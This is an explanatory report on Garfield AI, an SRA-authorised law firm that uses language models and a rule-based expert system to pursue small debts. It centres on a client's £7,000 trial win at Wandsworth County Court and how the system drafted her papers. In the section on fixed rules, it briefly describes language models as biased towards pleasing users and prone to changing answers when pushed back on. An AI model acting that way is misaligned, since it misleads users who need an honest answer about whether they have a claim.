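# Garfield AI's pre-trial work in the £7,000 unpaid-fees case at Wandsworth County Court

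## The dispute, the court and what is on record

Garfield AI is an English law firm that pursues debts of up to £10,000 through the courts for its clients. Software does most of the work that a client would normally pay a solicitor to do. In June 2026 the firm announced that a client had won a contested trial at Wandsworth County Court, in south-west London. The judge awarded her £7,000 in unpaid fees and dismissed her opponent's counterclaim. The firm's software ("the system") had prepared her papers, from the first demand letter to the bundle of documents for the hearing, and a human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case. Most of the firm's earlier cases had settled before trial, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, and this was the first to go to trial against an opponent with lawyers.

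### The parties and their quarrel

The client, Tamires Camal Taquidir, is a freelance human resources (HR) consultant. She had done HR work for a hospitality business, which the press reports do not name, and the two disagreed over payment. One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers where Li practises, says the claim arose from an alleged oral agreement at a bar in Kensington some years earlier. The two sides gave conflicting accounts of it, and the court had to decide whether there had been an agreement and, if so, on what terms.

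English law enforces most spoken contracts, but they are harder to prove than written ones. A claimant must persuade the judge that her version is more likely than not to be true. Without a signed document, the judge must rely on witnesses and any messages, invoices or past payments that support their accounts. The sum in this case was small, but the question the judge had to answer was less straightforward than PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* implies in calling it "a straightforward debt dispute".

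Nearly every account gives the sum as £7,000. The Lawyer Portal (2026), a careers site for aspiring lawyers, puts the original debt at around £5,000, with interest making up the rest, and the counterclaim at £1,500, but gives no source for either figure. The £5,000 figure is plausible. Statutory interest on late commercial payments is eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, so £5,000 would take roughly three years to grow to £7,000, and the alleged agreement was some years old. Vioque (2026), in *AI Law Firm Wins First UK Case To Recover Freelancer's Fees*, describes the debt as "unpaid commissions", while other reports call it fees. The details of the counterclaim are not public.

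Philip Young, a solicitor, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded Garfield (legal name Garfield.Law Limited) in 2023. Young had spent eight years at the international firm Baker & McKenzie and co-founded a London firm specialising in commercial disputes in 2009, according to a conference biography (Boussias Events, *Philip Young*). The Law Gazette, the trade paper for solicitors in England and Wales, described Garfield at its launch as a startup with five employees. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which authorises and disciplines solicitors and law firms, called it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised and said that named human solicitors would answer for its output (*SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*). Press reports date the approval to April or May 2025, but the regulator's announcement gives no effective date for the licence.

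### The court and the two kinds of lawyer

The County Court hears civil disputes in England and Wales, such as those over debts, broken contracts, evictions and injuries. A single judge normally decides, without a jury, and the decision binds the parties but no other court. The Wandsworth decision therefore set no legal precedent, although NZ Lawyer's *An AI law firm just won its first court case* refers to "a regulated precedent, confirmed by a court".

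Most claims of up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, a simplified procedure meant to be usable without a lawyer. The rules on evidence and disclosure (the duty to show the other side relevant documents) are much lighter than in larger cases, and the judge can run the hearing however she thinks fair. The winner normally recovers court fees and some expenses but very little of her legal fees, so hiring a lawyer to pursue a few thousand pounds can cost much of the sum claimed.

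English lawyers are mainly either solicitors or barristers. A solicitor takes on the client, gives advice, writes letters, and prepares and files the court papers. A barrister specialises in arguing cases before a judge, is usually self-employed, and is normally brought into a case, or "instructed", by a solicitor. Solicitors may also argue cases in the County Court, and anyone may argue their own case there. For Taquidir, Garfield did the solicitor's work and instructed Li shortly before the trial.

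The hospitality business had a conventional law firm and a barrister. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* reports that the law firm acted at every stage, while Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* reports that the business instructed solicitors at about the time it brought its counterclaim. The difference matters a little for judging the system's early letters, because it is unclear whether a solicitor was reading them for the business.

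### From demand to judgment

A creditor begins with a letter before claim, a formal demand that gives the debtor a last chance to pay. If the debtor does not pay, the creditor starts proceedings by filing a claim form, paying a fee and setting out the facts she relies on and the sum she wants in a document called the particulars of claim. A debtor who ignores the claim can lose by default. To contest it, the debtor files a defence, usually within two to four weeks, and may add a counterclaim, which is a claim against the creditor in the same proceedings. The creditor must then answer any counterclaim or risk losing that part of the case by default.

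Next, both sides fill in a directions questionnaire, which gives the court the information it needs to choose a track and set a timetable. Since 2024 most small money claims have also gone through free telephone mediation. If the parties still cannot settle, they exchange the documents they rely on and their witness statements, which are written evidence that each witness signs as true. One side, usually the claimant, assembles the trial bundle, a page-numbered set of the documents the judge and advocates will need. After the hearing the judge either gives a decision immediately or "reserves" judgment, which means taking time to consider and giving it later.

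Young said in Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* that Taquidir used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial. He said it produced the letter before claim, the particulars of claim, the answer to the counterclaim, the directions questionnaire, four witness statements and the trial bundle. The hearing lasted three hours and involved seven witnesses, according to a Telegraph report relayed in ThePrint's *AI firm beats human lawyers to win £7,000 case in UK court* (2026). Young said a small claim usually has a one-hour hearing with a decision at the end.

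### The dates

Reports of the case contradict each other on when it took place. The likeliest sequence is this:

- 14 May 2026: the hearing at Wandsworth. The judge reserves judgment.
- Between then and 22 June 2026, probably in June: the judge finds for Taquidir and dismisses the counterclaim.
- 22 June 2026, a Monday: Garfield announces the win.

Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* and Solicitors Journal both date the hearing to 14 May. NZ Lawyer dates Garfield's win at Wandsworth to 22 June, and The Lawyer Portal, in an article from the end of August, also puts Li in court that day. Both seem to have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the trial. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026), published on 23 June, says the win was "last week", which does not match the hearing date either.

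Sources disagree on the date of the judgment. The Law Gazette reported in June that the award had come "earlier this month", while PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, says the judge ruled in May. She reserved judgment at the hearing, so that account may have confused the date of the hearing with the date of the ruling. She may also have ruled in less than three weeks, before the end of May. The court's order would show the date.

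The loser of a small claim needs permission to appeal and normally has 21 days from the decision to seek it. Even if the judge ruled on the day of the announcement, that period would have ended on 13 July. About a week after the announcement, the City law firm Slaughter and May wrote that there was no public indication that the defendant intended to appeal. No report of an appeal has appeared since.

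The court awarded Taquidir £7,000, but there is no report that the business has paid. Scottish Legal News' *England* and The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026) both describe her as "recovering" the money, as do her barrister's chambers, but lawyers often use "recover" to mean that a court has awarded a sum. A judgment of this kind is an order to pay, usually within 14 days. If the debtor does not pay, the creditor has to apply, and pay another fee, for bailiffs or for an order against the debtor's bank account. Taquidir has said that she is delighted with the result, but this does not show whether she has received the money.

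Reports of the firm's overall record are similarly loose. Legal Futures gives Garfield's figure as more than £500,000 "recovered or resolved" across more than 600 claims. Several other outlets shortened the phrase to "recovered".

### The claim to be first

Much of the coverage came from one sentence in the firm's announcement. The Law Gazette quotes Garfield describing the case as the first trial "won with the support of a regulated AI lawyer anywhere in the world". Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* describes it in nearly the same words. On LinkedIn, Young went further and called it the first trial "ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition".

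The announcement's claim depends on the word "regulated". Garfield was the first purely AI-based firm authorised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and NZ Lawyer reports that it is still the only one of its kind licensed anywhere. If that is right, the first trial Garfield won was bound to be the world's first, regardless of how well the system drafted the papers. The claim is still loosely worded, because the regulator authorised a firm and no body has licensed software as a lawyer. One Essex Court more carefully describes Garfield as "a regulated AI law firm".

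Nobody can check Young's LinkedIn version of the claim, which drops the qualification. People without lawyers have used chatbots to prepare their own cases since at least 2023, some of them against opponents with solicitors, and no court counts how many of them win. The post also leaves out Li. Anonymous readers immediately raised that objection in the comments on Legal Cheek's report, and one remarked that an AI had drafted some documents and a barrister had won the case.

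The Law Gazette wrote in its diary column that "some killjoys" had questioned the claim, but did not say who they were or whether they were lawyers. The columnist then asked the chatbot on Garfield's website the paper's standard interview questions. The chatbot replied "I am not a lawyer" when asked why it had become one.

### The judgment and the court papers

The judgment is unpublished, like most County Court judgments in small claims, so no account of the case includes the judge's reasons. People outside the case cannot tell which witnesses she believed, which documents she relied on, or whether she found fault with the papers. Young told Legal Futures that the judge "must have been aware" of Garfield's part, because its name was all over the court papers, and that she made no comment on it. A written judgment would help to confirm this account.

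The remaining evidence comes almost entirely from four people on the winning side, Young, Long, Taquidir and Li. Computer Weekly, Solicitors Journal and Scottish Legal News carry many of the same quotations, evidently from the firm's announcement, so their agreement does little to corroborate it. The hearing was in principle open to the public, but the coverage began more than five weeks later, and reporters seem to have learned of the case from Garfield. The defendant and its lawyers do not appear to have given their own account. Li's account is the most useful of the four because he had to work from the system's papers in front of a judge, although Garfield had instructed him.

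Someone with no part in the case could learn more by obtaining some of its papers from the court under rule 5.4C of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern the civil courts in England and Wales. Once the defendant has filed a defence, anyone can generally pay a fee for copies of the "statements of case", which are the claim form, the particulars of claim, the defence, the counterclaim and the answers to them. The copies do not include attached documents. The rule also covers a judgment or order that the judge gave in public. If she gave her judgment aloud and never wrote it down, the applicant would have to pay for a transcript of the recording.

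Witness statements and anything else on the file are harder to get because the applicant needs the court's permission. In *Cape Intermediate Holdings v Dring* (2019) the UK Supreme Court held that a court may let outsiders see documents placed before the judge, and that the applicant must explain why access would serve open justice. The court then weighs that against any harm to the parties and the difficulty of finding the papers. A researcher who wanted to assess the system's drafting would have a reasonable argument for access. However, courts do not always keep trial bundles after a case ends, and the applicant would have to identify the case to the court office when the press has named only one party. Taquidir or Garfield could release the judgment themselves, but neither appears to have done so.

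## How Garfield's system produces a court document

Garfield's software uses large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, to read the client's documents and messages. LLMs predict likely text, so their mistakes tend to look plausible. An expert system controls what happens next. It is a conventional program that applies rules a specialist wrote in advance, and it always gives the same output for the same input.

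Most of what is public about the design comes from podcast interviews with the founders, Young and Long. The fullest is the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, from August 2025. The newest is *Daniel Long*, an episode of the firm's own podcast, Litigating AI, in which the two founders talk to each other. The episode appeared on 8 January 2026, but Long mentions that Google's Gemini 3 model had come out the week of the recording, which dates the conversation to November 2025, about six months before the Wandsworth hearing.

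### From invoice to claim record

A new user first goes through the identity and money-laundering checks that law firms must run. She then uploads her unpaid invoices, or imports them from her accounting software, adds the written contract if she has one, and explains the debt in a chat window. Long says most people write casually, and the system asks for any missing information.

The LLMs turn all this into a structured record of the claim, with separate entries for the parties, dates, sums and items of work. According to the American Arbitration Association interview, many LLMs run in parallel on a user's message to work out how different parts of the claim should change. For example, if a user typed "they paid £500 in March and the rest was due on the 30th", one model might propose a lower balance and another a new due date.

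Long borrowed this approach from software engineering, where programmers test an LLM's code before they use it. Breaking the claim into small entries lets the expert system easily check details such as whether a due date is in the past or whether a sum exceeds a limit. It is hard for a program to check whether a whole paragraph of legal prose is right.

### The fixed rules

Long said the system does not ask an LLM whether a claim looks valid. It uses "traditional flow control", meaning ordinary if-then instructions. Young described several of the rules in The Geek in Review's *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025) and in Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*. In simplified form, they are:

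- If the claim is for more than £10,000, stop.
- If payment fell due more than six years ago, stop, unless the contract is a deed (a more formal kind of signed document), in which case allow twelve years.
- If the contract contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private tribunal, stop.

The system also works out what interest the user can claim. The expert system tracks the court's deadlines and offers the user only the options available at each stage.

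An LLM would probably get most of these questions right, but it might change its answer if the user rephrased the question or pushed back. Long said LLMs are more biased towards pleasing people than most humans are, which is a problem in a system that has to tell users when they have no claim.

The expert system applies its fixed legal rules consistently, but an LLM supplies much of the evidence they depend on. If an LLM misreads an invoice from 2019 as one from 2020, the limitation rule may pass an expired claim, and it will do so every time it is given the same wrong date. If an LLM overlooks the arbitration clause on page nine of a contract, the rule for such clauses won't be applied.

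### Why the expert system is in charge

The founders worried most about hallucination, in which an LLM produces false but plausible statements. Young said they put the expert system in charge because it is predictable and can limit what the LLMs do.

Long first wrote the procedure as a single block of if-then instructions, which quickly became unmanageable. He replaced it with a separate module for each stage of a claim, listing the actions available at that stage. After the court issues a claim, for example, the debtor can pay, ignore it, admit it or defend it, and each response leads to a defined next step. Even if an LLM got the procedure wrong, it could not send the claim down a route that does not exist.

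Long calls these stages "closed problem spaces", which Young explains as a series of steps with fairly well-defined inputs and outputs. Long said the flowchart Young first showed him was "anything but closed and simple", but that its many branches do eventually end. The system is also closed to unrelated questions. When the Law Gazette's columnist asked the chatbot about its career highs and lows, it replied that it did not know and referred him to support.

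The description suits court procedure better than evidence, because no list of options can cover everything two people might have said in a bar or every reason a business might give for not paying. Young told The Geek in Review that debtors defend only about 2 to 5% of small debt claims, and he called defended cases the riskiest part of the work. At that rate, 12 to 30 of the roughly 600 claims Garfield had handled by June 2026 would have been defended, and probably fewer, since many debtors pay after the first letter. The Wandsworth claim was defended, so it relied on one of the least-used parts of the system.

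Long doubts that he would ever hand the rules over to LLMs, even reliable ones. He said it would save the work of writing the rules, but the LLMs would run them inefficiently. Without that handover, someone has to rewrite the rules whenever the procedure changes.

### Drafting and approval

Corsino San Miguel, writing for the Law Society of Scotland's journal, described Garfield as translating legal procedure into "executable architecture". That is a fair description of the rules, but it doesn't explain how the system writes. Long says the expert system handles much of the document generation, and Young says many small-claims documents follow templates. A letter before claim is probably mostly standard wording, with names, dates and sums from the claim record. An LLM presumably writes the text that a template cannot supply, such as an account of a disputed conversation, but the founders have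 not described how.

Before anything goes out, the system shows the user what it has extracted and drafted, and she can correct either. The Law Gazette reported that the Solicitors Regulation Authority made her approval a condition of authorising the firm, so the system cannot take a step on its own. Once she has paid and Young has reviewed the document, the expert system emails it, posts it or files it with the court.

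This is similar to a solicitor asking a client to check a draft. The client knows the facts best, but the check works only if she reads carefully. Young's favourite example of the system's efficiency is a different case from Taquidir's, in which a user spent four minutes on the platform and the debtor paid about £7,000 after one letter. Four minutes is long enough to check a name and a sum, but hardly long enough to compare a draft with a contract. A client may also approve a document that leaves out something important because she does not know it matters.

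### A wrong company number

Long gave company numbers as an example of what the system has to work out. Every company on the UK register has its own number, and an LLM that finds one on an invoice must identify which company it belongs to.

Suppose that Alder HR Ltd invoices Bistro Nine Ltd for £4,000. The only company number on the invoice is Alder's, in small print at the foot of the page, and an LLM records it as Bistro Nine's. Or suppose that the LLM takes a number from Bistro Nine's order form that actually belongs to its parent company, Bistro Nine Holdings Ltd. The checks would deal with the two mistakes differently:

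| Check | Alder's own number | The parent company's number |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the number | Misses it | Misses it |
| £10,000 limit and limitation period | Misses it | Misses it |
| Companies House lookup that compares names | Catches it | Catches it only if the names must match exactly |
| User's review | Catches it if the screen shows the registered name | Catches it if she knows which company hired her |

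Young says the system automatically looks up a corporate debtor at Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies, retrieves the debtor's status and latest accounts, and gives a view on whether it can pay. He has not said whether the system also compares the registered name with the name on the invoice. If it does not, Alder's owner would receive a solvency report on her own company.

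Naming the parent company is the more dangerous mistake because it is a real business with a similar name and perhaps the same address. Alder's owner could easily approve the draft and sue a company that owes her nothing.

Even when the company number is right, the latest accounts the lookup finds can be up to 21 months out of date, because a private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file them. Sole traders are not on the register.

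### The connection to the court

Young said the system sends claim forms and other documents to the County Court and receives data back through an API, which lets two programs exchange data directly. He did not say which of the court's services it uses.

One possibility is the Civil Bulk Upload Service, formerly called Secure Data Transfer. According to the government's *Make multiple claims using the Civil National Business Centre* (2014), the service is for banks, utilities and councils that make ten or more claims a day, although there is no minimum. A Ministry of Justice practice direction allows lawyers acting for clients to use the centre that runs the service. Another possibility is Online Civil Money Claims. According to *Changes to low-value claims* (Allchorne, Folan and colleagues, 2025), lawyers have had to use it for most money claims of up to £25,000 since 28 July 2025, but claims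 made through the bulk centre are exempt.

The bulk service's public specification, *CNBC Customer Interface Definition* (2025) by de Chastelain, Forde and colleagues, lists the automatic checks on a new claim. The service rejects a claim if the defendant has no address, if the postcode is outside England and Wales, or if the claimant asks for interest from a future date. It accepts claims of up to £99,999.99, so it would not enforce the small-claims limit for Garfield. The claim data has no field for a company number, so neither of the mistakes in the example would trigger an error. The checks also do not compare the claimant's name with the defendant's.

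The service also leaves little room for the claimant's case. The particulars of claim can have at most 24 lines of 45 characters, or 1,080 characters. If the claimant asks for interest, standard wording takes six of those lines. If she needs more space, she can promise to send separate particulars within 14 days, but that promise takes another three lines and leaves her 675 characters on the form.

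Every claim must also include a statement of truth, in which the claimant formally confirms that she believes the facts in the claim are true. The service checks that the statement is marked "true" and that the signature box contains a name, but it cannot check the facts.

### Testing with simulated users

Long said the team spends more time testing the system than building it. In conventional tests, a programmer supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. In others, an LLM plays a user who has a small debt to recover, or who wrongly thinks she has one, and the team checks whether the system classifies her correctly and whether she gets stuck. The team can run many of these conversations at once, which helps because the procedure has many branches. LLMs also review real users' sessions for signs that something went wrong.

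Testing with simulated users is a sensible way to find dead ends and wrong turnings, but it is a weaker test of the documents themselves. Whoever sets up a simulated user can decide the true facts in advance, whereas a real client may misremember them, leave out an awkward email or not know what the other side will say. A simulated conversation also cannot show whether a judge would find a witness statement convincing.

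Garfield has not published results from any of these tests. Young said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that the firm could "track mathematically" the quality of its output, but he gave no error rate. The firm has not named its models either, and the Law Gazette reported only that the system used an "enterprise grade" LLM.

It is also unclear which version of the system worked on Taquidir's case. Garfield could not lawfully have issued a claim for her before its authorisation in spring 2025, so the court papers must have been produced between then and the hearing in May 2026. The team was changing the software throughout that period, so her claim form and trial bundle may have come from quite different versions. Young's step-by-step description to The Geek in Review in May 2025 included a bundle, a short written argument and a note advising the user to wear a suit.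 It did not include witness statements, so the firm may have added them later.

The basic process seems to have stayed the same. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026), published two months after the hearing, describes users uploading documents and approving drafts, and Young reviewing what the system generates.

### The bar on case law

The regulator also barred the system from proposing case law, meaning earlier court decisions that support an argument. LLMs are prone to inventing such decisions, and judges have criticised lawyers for citing the invented ones. Legal Futures reported that the regulator called case law "a high-risk area" for LLMs. The public accounts do not explain how Garfield enforces this rule. It could use templates that have no place for a case, or a filter that removes citations, either of which would be more reliable than instructing an LLM not to cite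 cases.

The ban on proposing case law makes little difference to the client in most small debt claims, because the arguments are about facts. The system can still apply legislation, such as the time limits for bringing a claim. The ban could matter more in a case like Taquidir's. In *Blue v Ashley* (2017), for example, the High Court decided that a businessman's promise of £15 million, made over drinks in a London pub, was not serious enough to create a contract. A barrister defending a claim about an agreement in a bar might well cite that decision, and Garfield's system could not propose a case in reply, though Taquidir's barrister could. No report indicates whether either side relied on earlier cases.

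The bar doesn't prevent other kinds of error. An LLM can get a fact wrong as easily as it can invent a case, and it can also misread a contract. If payment was due 30 days after the customer approved the work, but the LLM records it as due 30 days after the invoice, the system will calculate interest from the wrong date. Omissions are even harder to catch. If the user doesn't mention that the customer complained about the work, the invoice won't show it, and the complaint may not come to light until the customer files a defence.

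### When the agreement was oral

As Young describes it, the system starts from an invoice and a written contract is optional, so the lack of a signed contract would not have stopped Taquidir from using it. Reports do not say whether she had sent invoices. She would have had to supply the terms of any oral agreement mainly from her own account, by typing them into the chat window or uploading messages that set them out.

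The user's approval is a weaker check when the contract is oral. She has no written payment date to compare with the draft, only her own memory, which is where the information came from. An LLM might turn "he said he'd pay me monthly, more or less" into "the defendant agreed to pay monthly". A user who sincerely believes she is owed the money may not notice that the draft is firmer than her recollection. The other side's barrister could then ask her about the difference at trial.

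Applying the limitation rule is also less certain when the agreement was oral. The six years normally run from the date payment fell due, and parties who disagree about the terms may well disagree about that date. The system can only apply the rule to the date the claimant gives.

The expert system could still help by requiring the details of an oral agreement before it drafts anything, though neither founder has said whether it does. Under the court rules, a claimant who relies on such an agreement should set out the words used, who said them to whom, and when and where. These details would be hard to fit into 1,080 characters, so a claim like Taquidir's would probably need separate particulars if it went through the bulk service.

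## The demand letter, the claim and the answer to the counterclaim

### The letter before claim

Taquidir turned to Garfield after attempts to settle had failed, according to Legal Cheek and *Garfield AI's first court victory*, by the law firm Foot Anstey. The system then drafted her letter before claim. Young told Litigating AI that users can start with a polite reminder instead, and can send letters on Garfield's letterhead, their own or a plain one. Garfield discourages the plain version because it thinks the others have more effect on debtors. The text of Taquidir's letter is not public.

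Before suing a company, a creditor has to follow a general practice direction on pre-action conduct. Ashurst's *Quickguide preaction conduct in the English courts* says the demand letter should be concise but explain the basis of the claim, what the claimant wants and how she calculated the sum. In a straightforward case, the debtor should reply within 14 days. If a business is pursuing an individual or a sole trader, a separate protocol for debt claims gives the debtor 30 days and a standard reply form. A "hospitality business" could be a company or a sole trader, so the system needed the debtor's legal status to follow the right rules.

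Writing a demand letter for an unpaid invoice takes little judgement when there is a signed contract, but when the contract was oral, the letter commits the claimant to a version of the conversation. *Drafting Documents for Small Claims Cases*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, says that a judge may look at the letter at the final hearing, and the other side's barrister can exploit any difference between it and the later papers.

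Deka Chambers' *What Corbyn can teach commercial litigators* (2021) advises a claimant who relies on an oral agreement to get as many documents as possible from the other side before issuing the claim, so that she can check the terms she alleges against the records. The practice direction obliges the parties to exchange only "key documents" at this stage, so she may have to ask for more. A careful solicitor in Taquidir's case might have used the demand letter to request the business's internal messages about her fees. Nobody has said whether Garfield's letter did so.

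Citizens Advice's *Making a small claim* says a debtor who disputes the claim should reply with reasons, identify the facts it disagrees with and mention any counterclaim it plans to make. Early notice of a counterclaim lets the creditor look for evidence against it before paying a court fee. Young says only that the business refused to pay at each stage.

### The claim form and the particulars

The claim form identifies the parties, the nature of the claim and the sum. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 16* requires a company's full registered name, including "Limited" or "plc", so an LLM that confused a company with its parent would enter the wrong name. The ministry's *Part 16* requires the particulars of claim to include "a concise statement of the facts on which the claimant relies". If the contract was in writing, the claimant should attach a copy.

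For most of Garfield's claims, this is close to form-filling. If the debtor ignores the claim, the claimant can request default judgment. For a fixed sum, court staff normally enter it without a judge examining the evidence, so a mistake in the claimant's account of the deal may never be noticed.

An oral agreement takes more work because there is no written contract to attach, so the claimant must state in the particulars what was said, who said it, when and where. If she relies on conduct, such as regular payments, she must describe it in similar detail.

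Take an invented example, using the two companies from the earlier one. Priya Alder owns Alder HR Ltd and says that Bistro Nine Ltd owes her company £4,000 for finding it a chef. She might write: "The defendant agreed to pay the claimant's recruitment fee and has not done so." That leaves out almost everything the rules call for. A fuller version would be:

On 8 May 2023, at about 7pm in the bar of the Crown Hotel, Leeds, Priya Alder (for the claimant) and Tom Rennie (a director of the defendant) made an oral agreement. Mr Rennie said to Ms Alder, "Find me a head chef and I'll pay you ten per cent of the first year's salary." Ms Alder replied, "Done, payable the day they start." Mr Rennie said, "Fine." The claimant introduced Ana Duarte, who started work for the defendant on 3 July 2023 on a salary of £40,000. The defendant therefore owed the claimant £4,000 on that date. It has paid nothing.

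This is about 560 characters long, so it would just fit in the bulk service's box with the standard wording on interest. A description of an agreement reached over several conversations would be too long for the box.

The fuller version is more useful to the judge but riskier for Alder. Bistro Nine now has to say whether Rennie was in the bar, whether he spoke those words and, if not, what he said. If Alder remembers only "about ten per cent", though, she will have signed a statement of truth for an account more definite than her memory. Lawyers often avoid this problem by pleading that someone spoke "words to the effect that" he would pay.

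The drafter also has to anticipate how the defendant will attack the agreement. St John's Chambers' *Nil by mouth the problem with oral agreements* (2021) identifies one of the main arguments as uncertainty, meaning that the alleged terms are too vague to bind anyone. Courts are reluctant to find a commercial deal too vague, especially if one side has acted on it. Alder should therefore plead that she found the chef and that Bistro Nine hired her, as paragraph 3 does. She should also mention any text or email that records the fee, since courts accept electronic messages as evidence of a contract's terms.

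A cautious lawyer might add an alternative claim. If two parties agree on a service but never fix the price, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 entitles the supplier to a reasonable charge. Alder could claim £4,000 under the agreed terms or, if the judge found that the parties had never settled on ten per cent, a reasonable fee for the work. She should include the alternative from the start, because a reply to the defence must not bring in a new claim and she would need the court's permission to amend the original one.

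That option was relevant to Taquidir because the business disputed the terms of the agreement as well as its existence, but it does not suit a system designed around fixed debts very well. Reports do not say whether her particulars included it, though she probably did not need it because she won the full sum.

### Interest and the £5,000 figure

A claimant who wants interest must state in the particulars whether she claims it under the contract, under a statute or on some other basis. If she is claiming a fixed sum, she must also give the interest rate, the start and end dates, the total interest up to the end date and the daily amount after it. The end date cannot be later than the day the court issues the claim.

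If the contract does not provide for interest, a claimant can choose between two statutes. Section 69 of the County Courts Act 1984 lets the judge award simple interest at any rate the judge thinks fit, and claimants normally ask for 8%. The Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998 covers contracts between businesses for goods or services. It gives the creditor interest at eight percentage points above base rate, plus a fixed £70 on a debt of between £1,000 and £9,999.99. Taquidir was a freelancer selling services to a business, so she could probably use the 1998 Act even though the contract was oral.

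The commercial rate depends on when the debt became late. It is set using the base rate on the last 30 June or 31 December before interest starts to run, and it stays fixed until the debtor pays. The rate was 11.75% for debts that became late in the first half of 2026, but a debt from 2021 would still accrue interest at 8.1%.

This helps to test The Lawyer Portal's account, in which a debt of about £5,000 grew to about £7,000 with interest. The growth needed is 40%, and simple interest produces it in 40 divided by the annual rate:

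| When interest began | Annual rate | Time for £5,000 to reach £7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any date, at the usual court rate | 8% | 5 years |
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 8.1% | 4.9 years |
| July to December 2022 | 9.25% | 4.3 years |
| January to June 2023 | 11.5% | 3.5 years |
| July to December 2023 | 13% | 3.1 years |
| January to December 2024 | 13.25% | 3.0 years |

If the £7,000 included interest up to the judgment, the debt probably became late in about 2021 or 2023. A debt of exactly £5,000, with interest running from 1 July 2023, would have reached about £6,865 by the hearing, or £6,935 with the fixed £70, which a reporter could fairly round to £7,000. A debt that became late in 2024 could have reached at most about £6,640 by the announcement.

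If £7,000 was the total on the claim form, the debt must be older. Garfield could not have issued the claim before spring 2025, and interest on the form stops at the date of issue. For a claim issued in 2025, interest would have had to start in 2020 or early 2021. Those dates are within the six-year limitation period, though the earliest are close to the limit.

The £5,000 figure is therefore arithmetically possible but unconfirmed, and other accounts suggest otherwise. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, describes an unpaid invoice of nearly £7,000, and Legal Futures refers to "unpaid fees totalling £7,000". If they are right, the fees alone came to about £7,000 and any interest should have been added to that, but no report mentions interest. The Lawyer Portal is the only source for both the £5,000 figure and the £1,500 counterclaim.

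The choice of statute can noticeably affect a small claim. Alder's £4,000 became overdue in July 2023, so she could claim £520 a year in interest under the 1998 Act, compared with £320 at 8%. Young has not said how the system chooses between the statutes.

### The counterclaim

A defendant must admit each allegation in the particulars, deny it or require the claimant to prove it. A defendant who denies an allegation must give reasons and set out any different version of events. If the business in Taquidir's case followed the rules, its defence gave its own account of the conversation in Kensington.

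The claimant may file a reply to the defence but does not have to. If she doesn't file one, that does not mean she accepts the defence, and the defendant still has to prove what it has said. The Court of Appeal made this point in *Zanatta v Metroline Travel* (2023), which the blog Civil Litigation Brief discusses.

The rules published by the Ministry of Justice treat a counterclaim as a claim in its own right, so the claimant becomes the defendant to it. If the court enters a default judgment against her on the counterclaim, she has to apply to set it aside, however strong her own claim is.

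The answer to a counterclaim is easier to get wrong because its two parts can have different deadlines. The reply is due with the directions questionnaire, but the defence to the counterclaim is normally due 14 days after the claimant receives the counterclaim, which may be sooner. Lawyers usually combine the two in one document. *The Claims Process*, a guide by the law firm Rollits, recommends filing the reply before the questionnaire if possible. An expert system is well suited to tracking these deadlines, provided that someone has recorded in it that the defence includes a counterclaim.

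Writing the answer is harder, because its contents depend on what the other side has alleged. Suppose that Bistro Nine defends Alder's claim and counterclaims £1,500. It says that Rennie agreed to pay only if the chef stayed for three months, that she left after five weeks, and that it then had to hire an agency chef. Alder has to answer each allegation separately:

| Bistro Nine's allegation | A sensible answer | What follows |
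|---|---|---|
| Rennie said he would pay only if the chef stayed three months | Deny it and repeat what he did say | The judge decides whom to believe |
| The chef left after five weeks | Admit it, if Alder knows it is true | Bistro Nine need not prove it |
| Bistro Nine paid an agency £1,500 for cover | Require proof, because Alder cannot know | Bistro Nine needs an invoice or a witness |

The alleged three-month condition, in the first row, matters most. If Alder ignores it, the rules treat her as admitting it, unless the rest of her answer makes her case on that point clear. The admission would damage her own claim as well as her defence, because the chef did not stay for three months. By contrast, Bistro Nine must prove the £1,500 unless she expressly admits it.

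An LLM could split a defence into numbered allegations and ask the user about each one, which would suit Garfield's method of breaking a claim into small entries. But users do not naturally answer in the categories the rules provide. Alder might type "yes she left but that was their fault, they cut her hours". This admits the departure and adds a new fact, which could be a good answer to the counterclaim if Alder can prove it. Someone has to notice that Alder needs evidence from the chef, and that the new fact must not contradict the original particulars.

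The drafter must also see how the two claims affect each other. A defendant can deduct money it says the claimant owes it from what it has to pay, which lawyers call a set-off. On The Lawyer Portal's figures, Taquidir would have received £5,500 if the judge had accepted both her claim and the counterclaim. If her claim had failed and the counterclaim had succeeded, she would have owed £1,500.

The judge dismissed the counterclaim against Taquidir after a full hearing, so the answer the system drafted was at least good enough to avoid a default judgment. It is hard to say how much more the document contributed. The judge may have dismissed the counterclaim because the business's witnesses were unconvincing or because its loss was unproven.

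PYMNTS reports that the case went beyond the settlement stage only because of the counterclaim. That is doubtful, because a defence alone would have sent the claim towards a hearing, and the business disputed that there was an agreement. The counterclaim may still have made settlement harder, since each side believed the other owed it money.

### The directions questionnaire

The directions questionnaire is the most routine of these documents. On the small claims track, each party gives contact details, a preferred court, the number of witnesses, any dates when they cannot attend, and any need for an interpreter or expert evidence. The parties also state whether they agree that the small claims track is suitable and whether a judge could decide the case without a hearing. If a claimant does not return the form and then ignores a reminder, the court can strike out the claim.

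The user can type in most of this information, but a few answers need thought. Agreeing to a decision on the papers would have been a serious mistake for Taquidir, because the case depended on whose account of a conversation the judge believed. The number of witnesses also matters, because the court uses it to decide how long to set aside. Seven witnesses in three hours averages about 26 minutes each, before any time for the barristers' arguments. In a standard one-hour slot, they would have had less than nine minutes each, and the court might have had to adjourn.

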